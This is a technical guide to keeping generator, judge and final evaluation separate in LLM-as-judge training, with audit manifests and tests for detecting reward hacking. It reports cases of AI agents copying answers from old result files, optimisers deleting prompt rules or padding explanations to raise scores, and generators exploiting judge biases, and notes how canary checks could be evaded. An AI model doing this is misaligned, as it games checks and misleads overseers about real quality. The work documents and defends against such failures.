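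Much of the evidence for these rules comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on several months of running loops in which one language model rewrites another's prompt to raise its score. Most of the work was contract review. The weights never changed, but the loops still had a generator, a judge that scored its answers and a test that decided whether the answers had improved. Because the models all came from one family, most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and outsiders can't rerun the company's internal systems, the incidents in the report are more useful than its percentages.

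Wahi eventually built the access limits into the system's design. One coordinating agent holds all the files and tools, and the models that diagnose failures, draft changes and review them can only receive and return text. Automatic checks screen each proposed change, and no model can overrule a rejection. Over about fifty iterations, these checks blocked three changes containing instructions for the agent to read files or run commands.

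The rules also have to agree. Wahi's written instructions let the drafting model make up to four edits and add three examples per turn, but the automatic check normally rejected anything over two edits or one example. The limits were in separate files, and nobody had kept them consistent. This mismatch wasted only a few attempts, but a similar one in a folder's permissions could expose an answer key.

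### Splits and outside labels

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (public bodies in nine countries and the European Union), recommends dividing test questions into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result. Nobody should look at the last set during tuning.

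A judge, like a generator, needs to be tested on records that were not used to tune it. Wahi tuned the prompt of a code-quality judge on 15 directories of code until the judge gave exactly the reference score on 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, it matched the reference score on only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the original 12 still matched, the judge was right on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

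Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers had scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. The judge was probably tuned on the engineers' 15. If so, the source of the labels changed along with the directories. Wahi could point out this weakness only because the source of each label was on record, so a label file needs a column for who or what supplied each label.

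It should also keep the original human comment. In one of Wahi's contract sets, a program that imported reviewers' decisions marked a clause as compliant if it did not find a particular piece of text. The program labelled one agreement compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost a point for it. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse. The error was traceable because the reviewers' comments still contradicted the labels.

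When the judge and generator share weights, outside labels that train the judge also train the generator, regardless of which account read the label file. *URPO* and *DeepSeekMath-V2* both used labels this way deliberately. The labelled questions then count as training questions and can't appear in the final evaluation. Labels used to measure the judge should also be kept separate from those that train it, or its measured accuracy will be too high.

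### Candidates and training verdicts

A company has to keep candidate answers on file with the checkpoint that generated them because a later judge may need to rescore the answers. If it keeps the scores but deletes the answers, it can't repeat Zhou's test of whether the judge has become more lenient.

The verdict file should contain the judge's raw text as well as the number a program extracted from it. In an early version of Wahi's loop, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores in the expected format, so the program reading its output recorded every score as 3 out of 5. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real verdicts had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop picked the broken prompt as the best. Only a person checking the result noticed the fault, though a count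 of unreadable verdicts would have exposed it at once.

The rubric alone doesn't identify a judge. Wahi changed a judge's output format to put reasons before the score, without changing the rubric, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more directories out of 54, and only three more than with the first version of the prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But two judges with the same weights and rubric clearly can give different scores, and a record without the full prompt would make them look identical.

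Merging scores of different kinds also hides judge hacking. One of Wahi's judges, which compared an agent's explanations with a human reviewer's, gave a lot of weight to certain terms. The optimiser exploited this by making the agent open every explanation with a fixed paragraph full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. Wahi could see this because the system scored the explanation separately from the decision about the clause, whereas a single combined score would have shown a large improvement.

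Access rules do less to keep the generator from learning what the judge rewards when the roles share weights. A company can keep the judge's rubric out of the generator's prompt, but the generator may already tend toward outputs the judge scores highly. Every reward in training also gives the generator information about how the judge scores. Separate records can't prevent this learning, but they do preserve evidence of it.

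### The answer key and the final verdicts

The most direct failure in Wahi's report was that agents copied the answers. In early tests, the agents had file tools and ran in folders that still held results from previous evaluations. An agent would list the files, open an old result and repeat the expected answer to the current case word for word. On one set of 47 contract cases, the score fell from 100% to 68.1% after Wahi removed the old files and the tools. Losing the tools may explain some of the drop, since a few agents got stuck trying to open files they could no longer reach. But on all six sets where agents had copied answers, the score was exactly 100%, and without copying it ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

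The agents never needed access to the answer key itself. A detailed log of final verdicts usually contains the expected answers, so it needs the same protection as the key.

Wahi discovered the copying by accident. The expected answer for one case wrongly treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal legal violation. The agents gave that answer, even though no honest reading of the contract could produce it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These "canary" cases can detect copying by routes that nobody anticipated, though an agent that copied selectively could evade detection by deliberately giving different answers to them.

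*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes similar precautions. Evaluators can delete files that reveal solutions, including a software project's version history, and stop agents from editing the files used for scoring. NIST also recommends publishing transcripts where possible. When people discovered that agents could exploit version histories on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, public logs let them assess how much this had affected the leaderboard.

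An outside body can hold the key, since a company's own administrators can change even the best file permissions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST has started that tests models on data their developers haven't seen.

Inside the loop, Wahi releases only one number from the held-out cases after each iteration, the share that passed. The models proposing changes never learn which of these cases failed. The number is crude when few cases are held out. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases.

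### When the evaluator is withdrawn

A final evaluator can become unavailable during a study. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended questions, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. For several benchmarks, the final evaluator was Claude Sonnet 4, from a different developer. Sonnet 4 had been retired by the time they ran additional experiments, so they switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

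They used the new evaluator to score every system in those experiments, including the starting model, and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones. The scores on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning, show why.

| Final evaluator | Starting model | After training with the standard settings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.97 | 62.82 | +8.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.1 | 41.3 | +4.2 |

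Training raised the model's score under both evaluators, although the gain was about half as large with the newer one. Comparing the trained model's score from the newer evaluator with the starting model's score from the older one would make training appear to have lowered the score by almost 13 points.

The two evaluators came from the same model family and agreed closely on most judgments. In a sample of 100 that people checked, each wrongly accepted one answer, but Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected 18 and Sonnet 4 wrongly rejected 13. A somewhat stricter successor can therefore change a benchmark score substantially.

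A company can't store the weights of a model that it rents from another company. It can record the model's name, version and date, but it can't restore the model if the provider withdraws it. It can also keep the generator's answers to the final questions, so that a new evaluator can grade old and new systems together. Without those answers, it has to run every old system again, assuming it still has them. In one of Wahi's loops, running the evaluation took about 45 million tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many as drafting and reviewing the change it tested. An evaluator with downloadable weights avoids the problem but may be weaker.

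### What is binding and what is advice

Most of the available guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The network's guide, which builds on this draft and is also voluntary, recommends that evaluators keep two complete logs, one of the tested model's work and one of the judge's grading. They should store these with the model version, the provider, all settings and the exact version of the code, and tag each log as coming from debugging, development or the final test. When they adjust prompts or rubrics, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

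The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) adds that evaluators should disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. Settings are easy to overlook. NIST ran one benchmark with internet access and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run it without, because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear rule.

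The European Union comes closer to making record-keeping a legal duty. According to the network's guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result isn't produced by a flaw in the test), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it in the EU's AI Act are binding, and a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets them. Reproducibility is hard to demonstrate without logs and settings, so the code gives signatories a strong reason to keep them.

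The network's guide recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot, which run evaluations and log the results in a standard way. The guide addresses outside evaluators who test models, not developers who train on a judge's scores. Those developers have to extend its advice themselves, most importantly by storing training verdicts and final verdicts separately, with different permissions for each.

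### A manifest for one iteration

A manifest is a short file that lists every input and output of a training iteration. It identifies each file by a hash, a string computed from the file's contents. Two different files practically never share a hash, even if they differ by only one character. Real hashes are longer than the eight characters shown here.

The example uses the maths tutor described earlier, which earns 1 for a correct final answer and up to 0.1 for clarity. In its seventh iteration, the clarity judge is a frozen copy of the checkpoint the generator starts from.

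```yaml
iteration: 7
code_version: 4be19d2

generator:
  account: gen-07
  start_weights: 7c1e40aa
  questions: a90f3b17            # training split, 4,000 questions
  sampling: temperature 1.0, 8 answers per question
  candidates: e27b905c           # 32,000 answers

judge:
  account: judge-07
  weights: 7c1e40aa              # same file as the generator's start
  prompt_and_rubric: 51d8e6f0    # clarity_v3
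  sampling: temperature 0, up to 2,048 tokens
  reads: e27b905c
  checked_against: 0f64c2be      # 600 grades from teachers
  verdicts: b83a17d9             # 32,000 verdicts, 37 unreadable

trainer:
  account: train-07
  reads: [a90f3b17, e27b905c, b83a17d9, c6027e4d]  # last: training key
  rewards: 92ee5a31              # 31,963 rewards
  end_weights: d45f08c3
  closed: 2026-11-03 16:40

final_evaluation:
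  account: eval-team
  weights_tested: d45f08c3
  questions: 3a7790eb            # 1,000 questions, also used in iteration 6
  answer_key: 68bd21f4
  grader: exact-match program
  started: 2026-11-04 09:00
  verdicts: f10c6d82

decisions_after_a_final_score:
  - 2026-10-30: iteration 6 scored 81.2%; replaced clarity_v2 with clarity_v3
```

The manifest lists the same weights hash for the generator and the judge, which shows that they share weights. Their accounts, prompts, settings and output files differ. When training ends, the company sends a hash of the manifest so far to an outside party, so it can't change that part undetected once the final score is known.

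An auditor who wants to confirm that no final verdict entered training can then work through five checks.

1. **Recompute the hashes.** If a file no longer matches its entry, someone has changed it.
2. **Trace the trainer's inputs.** The trainer read four files, and none of them is a file of final verdicts from this iteration or an earlier one. Someone could still have copied a few lines into another file, which would have a new hash. The auditor therefore also checks that every question in the training verdicts belongs to the training split and that none of them, even reworded, appears in the final split.
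3. **Recalculate the rewards.** The auditor compares each answer with the training key and adds the recorded clarity score. The 37 unreadable verdicts should have no reward, which leaves 31,963. If every recorded reward matches the calculation, the training key and the recorded judge scores explain all of them.
4. **Rerun the judge.** The auditor loads the recorded weights and prompt and grades a few hundred stored answers again. A model's output can vary a little even at temperature 0, as the network's guide warns, so the scores should agree closely but needn't be identical. A large difference suggests that the recorded scores came from something else, such as a different judge.
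5. **Read the access log.** The generator, judge and trainer accounts should never have opened the folder of final verdicts. Iteration 7's verdicts didn't exist until the day after training closed, so only those from earlier iterations could have leaked.

If all five checks succeed, the auditor can conclude that no final verdict entered the training data. But the decision log shows that on 30 October the developers saw the score for iteration 6 and rewrote the judge's prompt in response. The final evaluation of iteration 7 then used the same 1,000 questions. Because the score on those questions had already influenced the judge's prompt, the new score may reflect adaptive overfitting. The company should test iteration 7 on fresh questions before it publishes a result.

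The audit's hashes can show that nobody has altered a file, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. A company that controls every account could train the model in an unlogged run and write a clean manifest for a different run. In principle, the auditor could repeat the update from the recorded inputs and check whether it produces the same final weights. But large training runs rarely repeat exactly, so the auditor would have to accept a model that behaves much the same. It is easier to have someone outside the company hold the final questions and run the test, because then no company account can open the questions.

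## How can one tell that the roles have merged?

Records can show that no final verdict reached the trainer, but not that the judge's score still reflects the quality of the answers. Even when everyone follows the access rules, a generator can learn what its judge accepts, and a judge that is still being updated can become more lenient. In both cases the roles have in effect merged, because the score rises whether or not the answers improve. A team can catch this during training by comparing the score with a measure that training doesn't change.

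| Test | What to compute at each checkpoint | Warning sign | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge–truth gap | Share of held-out answers the judge accepts, minus the share the anchor finds correct | Gap widens while accuracy is flat or falling | Opposite errors cancel; the gap stays small when accuracy is high |
| False-positive rate at a fixed threshold | Share of wrong answers the judge accepts | A clear rise that lasts | Few wrong answers to count; labelling mistakes |
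| First judge against latest judge | Both versions' scores on the same saved answers | Latest version accepts more old wrong answers (judge drift), or first version accepts more new ones (generator change) | Flaws that both versions share |
| Judge of another lineage | Both judges' scores on the same new answers | One score rises while the other falls | Tricks and rubric flaws that affect both |
| Swapped answer order | Share of pairs whose winner changes when the answers trade places | A rising share | Mistakes the judge makes in either order |

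The gap should be measured on held-out questions, because accuracy on training samples may not peak until after hacking has begun. This happened in 33 of Wang's 42 runs with frozen judges.

### Counting the wrong answers that get through

A judge that outputs a probability needs a cut-off for acceptance. Wang set the cut-off before training and did not change it. A team that adjusts the cut-off at every checkpoint to keep the acceptance rate steady hides the inflation in the judge's scores that it is trying to detect.

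Wang defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the fooled fraction reached a set level in two consecutive five-step windows, so that one noisy window wouldn't count as onset. At a level of 0.3, the average onset ranged from about step 13 with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge to about step 49 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so checks every 50 steps would usually have come after hacking had begun.

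The false-positive rate can also rise when nothing is wrong, because once the generator stops making obvious mistakes, those that remain are the ones the judge finds hard to spot. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* when they trained Llama and Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, using a commercial classifier called Jev as the judge. In most runs, Jev confidently passed a growing share of the harmful responses. But in the main Llama run, the harmful responses it passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. A team should therefore also track $(1-p)f$, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted.

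Labeling mistakes also distort the false-positive rate. Wang checked 300 accepted answers that a program had marked wrong and found that it had misread 17. Human labels cause the same problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a rate computed from them measures agreement with the graders. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If graders wrongly fail 5% of the correct answers, 40 good answers join the 200 bad ones. The judge accepts 38 of the 40 and 20 of the 200, so its false-positive rate appears to be $58/240 \approx 24\%$ instead of 10%. The change in the measured rate between checkpoints is more reliable than the rate itself, as long as accuracy and the graders' habits stay about the same.

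### Has the judge changed, or have the answers?

Zhou had the original judge score both old and new wrong answers, so any increase in scores had to come from the answers. The reverse test holds the answers fixed and lets the judge vary. Li (2026) designed it in *Who Drifted* for companies that monitor a product with a rented judge, which the provider may update without notice. The current judge regularly re-scores a set of answers that people have already graded. The product cannot affect those scores, so if they shift, the judge has changed.

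Li tested this with a real update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed answers and one re-scoring for every five new items, the method detected the update in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed answers and a quarter as many re-scorings, it detected the update in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Li also made the judge artificially harsher, and in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset the smaller set led to the wrong conclusion that the product had got worse.

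Frequent checking causes false alarms. Li describes the usual practice as running a significance test at the 5% level every time a new score arrives. On streams where nothing had changed, this raised an alarm 75% of the time. The problem is milder for a training team with 20 checkpoints, where 20 independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. The team can divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, which is crude but adequate.

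Li's own method works like a series of bets. A stake starts at 1 and grows when the re-scored answers depart from the old pattern. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. One can therefore look as often as one likes. (Li runs several bets at once, for different criteria and directions, and raises the bar to match.)

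Re-scoring is cheap. At Li's prices, 200 calls to the stronger judge cost about 31 cents. Lee and colleagues re-scored 4,324 saved items for 14 cents when a new version of Jev came out. Jev had hardly drifted, as the two versions agreed on at least 98% of the items in every dataset. The new version also kept the old one's weakness, confidently passing 29 harmful responses on one human-labelled set where the old version had passed 30.

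A judge that is still being updated needs to be tested on both old and new answers. It may score old answers exactly as before but have become lenient towards a style its generator has since adopted, and only new answers can reveal that change.

### Two judges every 20 steps

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a good example of monitoring with a judge of another lineage in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the current generator's answers to a separate benchmark. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for training.

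In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores from Sonnet and GPT-4o mini both rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The reward on the training questions averaged 98% late in the run, so the problem was not visible in the training curve. The overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects, averaged about 40% late in the run.

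A large gap between the two judges' scores proves little by itself, because one judge may give consistently higher scores. Suppose the true quality at step $t$ is $q_t$, and the judges' scores are $q_t + b$ and $q_t + c$. The gap is $b - c$ at every step, so a constant bias can't make it widen.

Judges' errors are usually closer to fixed rates than to a constant bonus. A judge with fixed error rates accepts a share $f + p(1-m-f)$ of the answers, where $p$ is accuracy, $m$ is the share of correct answers it rejects, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The gap between two such judges' scores can grow as accuracy changes, but both scores still move in the same direction as accuracy, provided each judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. When one score rises and the other falls, the error rates of at least one judge must have changed.

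The judge at fault could in principle be Sonnet, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so they looked at the answers themselves. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit. This makes it much more likely that the training judge was at fault.

Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a question, so they remain comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer raises the reward every time. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave the largest model.

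| Questions | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Overclaim fraction, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout and almost 22 without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points better than letting the dropout run continue, so noticing the decline would have helped more than dropout did. Nearly every setting had only one run. For the smallest model, dropping half the medical criteria made no difference to Sonnet's average score.

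A second judge that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three frontier models from different families. Even where judges with the rubric preferred the trained generator, judges without it preferred the original model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, reports that judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts after training with a strong judge. The second judge should therefore sometimes grade without the rubric.

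Disagreement between judges can also exaggerate a problem. In Lee and colleagues' study, two human graders labelled as harmful only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and another model had flagged. The graders often disagreed, so that figure is rough. Agreement between two judges does not guarantee that they are right either, since Liu and colleagues' generator completely fooled a stronger judge.

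### Swapped answers and saved logs

Swapping the order of two answers requires no labels and only doubles the judging cost. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' live judge showed the warning sign when it reached a stable preference on fewer pairs after training than before. But a judge can pass this test and still be hacked, as happened to Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories, had the judge compare each pair in both orders, and discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts. In one run, the training judge's rating of the generator still climbed from step 320 to step 460 while a reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. (The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, where a larger difference predicts more wins.)

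None of these scores shows what the trick is. Someone has to read the answers to identify it, and comparing early answers with late ones helps. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in the judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They dated the onset of hacking by the size of the bonus the generator was collecting and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. An AI agent that searched the logs and compared checkpoints, without knowing the planted bias, found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A real judge has several biases at once, which probably makes the search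 harder.

### Why testing the judge once is not enough

Raychev and colleagues give a reason not to trust a judge solely because it was tested thoroughly before training. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. Smaller judges learned to reproduce its preferences, some by reasoning before they decided and others by answering immediately. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the others did at every size.

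Reasoning judges usually did worse as training judges. In seven of eight matched settings, the generator trained with the immediate-answer judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference. Its average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The same thing happened within a single reasoning judge's training, where a version saved at 79.2% accuracy produced a better generator than a later, more accurate version (82.3%).

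Immediate-answer judges may not be better. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, and the reference judge also answers immediately, so it may share the immediate-answer judges' biases. When another Qwen model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the immediate-answer side in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories on that side began with the same line. However, the accuracy test failed to predict the final ratings even though both used the same reference judge. Malik and colleagues found much the same with reward models. A benchmark can rule out a very poor judge, but the tests during training have to continue whatever the judge's benchmark score.

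### How many answers to audit

With $n$ audited answers and accuracy $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

for 200 answers and an accuracy of 0.6. The 95% margin is then about 7 points in either direction, and almost 10 points for the difference between two checkpoints with separate samples. Using the same questions each time narrows the second margin somewhat. An audit of this size can detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

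The false-positive rate needs more, because only wrong answers count towards it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $f_1$ to $f_2$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about

$$n_{wrong} = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)}{(f_2-f_1)^2}$$

wrong answers. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.20, this is $7.84 \times 0.25 / 0.01 = 196$, or roughly 200. If the generator is right 80% of the time, only one answer in five is wrong, so the team has to audit about 1,000 answers. At 95% accuracy it has to audit 4,000. Smaller changes cost far more, since detecting a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 takes about 680 wrong answers, or 3,400 audited ones at 80% accuracy.

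All this costs almost nothing with a hidden answer key. If human graders take three minutes per answer and cost $40 an hour, grading a thousand answers per checkpoint takes 50 hours and costs $2,000, or $40,000 for 20 checkpoints. If the answers are proofs that each take a mathematician half an hour at $100 an hour, a single checkpoint costs $50,000.

Adding a model's grades can make human grades a little more informative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) estimates that if the squared correlation between the two is 0.4, each human grade is worth about one and a half human grades used alone. This estimate doesn't apply directly to false-positive rates, however. It is usually more sensible to run the cheap tests at every checkpoint and save the large human audits for the start, a few fixed points, and after any alarm.

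### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a company trains a model to answer science questions, using a live judge's scores as the only reward. At each of four checkpoints, people grade 1,000 held-out answers. The figures are invented.

| Step | Judge score | Anchor accuracy | False-positive rate | Other-lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 12% | 68% |
| 200 | 77% | 71% | 32% | 71% |
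| 300 | 86% | 64% | 70% | 72% |

Progress was real over the first 100 steps. All three scores rose together, and the change in the false-positive rate was smaller than its standard error of 2.4 points. Wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 4.0% to 3.6% of all answers.

The team should stop at step 200. Since step 100, the judge score has risen 7 points, while accuracy has risen only one point, which is within the margin of error. The false-positive rate has risen by 20 points, about six standard errors, and accepted wrong answers now make up 9.3% of the total. After a smaller rise in the false-positive rate, the team could run another audit 20 steps later before deciding, but this rise is large enough to act on without one.

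Scores from the judge of the other model lineage would not have revealed the problem. They rose at step 200 and were still at 72% at step 300, although accuracy had dropped by 7 points. Anyone relying on them would have thought the generator was levelling off and might well have kept training.

To find out what changed, the team re-scores its saved wrong answers with the first judge and the latest one. The first judge accepts 10% of the wrong answers from step 0 and 27% of those from step 200. The latest judge accepts 14% and 32%. Of the 22-point rise since step 0, the newer answers account for 17 or 18 points and the more lenient judge for only 4 or 5, so freezing the judge would have left most of the problem in place.

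### After the alarm

The company should go back to the weights from step 100, even though step 200 has the highest measured accuracy. The two versions are equally accurate as far as anyone can tell, and the later one writes more wrong answers that pass inspection. The company should also discard the judge's verdicts from after step 100, since the trouble began sometime after that step.

The step-200 audit contains about 93 wrong answers that the judge accepted. These are the company's most useful examples of errors its judge misses. People should record what is wrong with each one and also label some answers from the discarded stretch of training. Part of this set can train or calibrate the next judge, and the rest should be held out to test it.

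For questions with a definite answer, it may be enough to have the judge commit to its own answer first. Otherwise the company needs a judge that is better at telling these particular answers from correct ones, which a model from another family won't necessarily be. *Jev-as-a-Reward* sensibly recommends that after a version update, the team repeat the offline checks, keep the old threshold if it still meets the original standard, and test the new version in training. Under the same rule, a different judge has to go through the whole process from the start, including setting a new threshold.

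Changing how the score is converted into a reward calls for the same caution. When Lee and colleagues kept Jev but rounded its probabilities to 0 or 1, the harmful responses it confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs, even though results on a standard safety benchmark still improved. The company could reasonably run a short trial with frequent audits before committing to the new arrangement.

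The company then has to draw a fresh final test set, because it used the audited questions to choose the stopping point, the weights to restore and the new judge.
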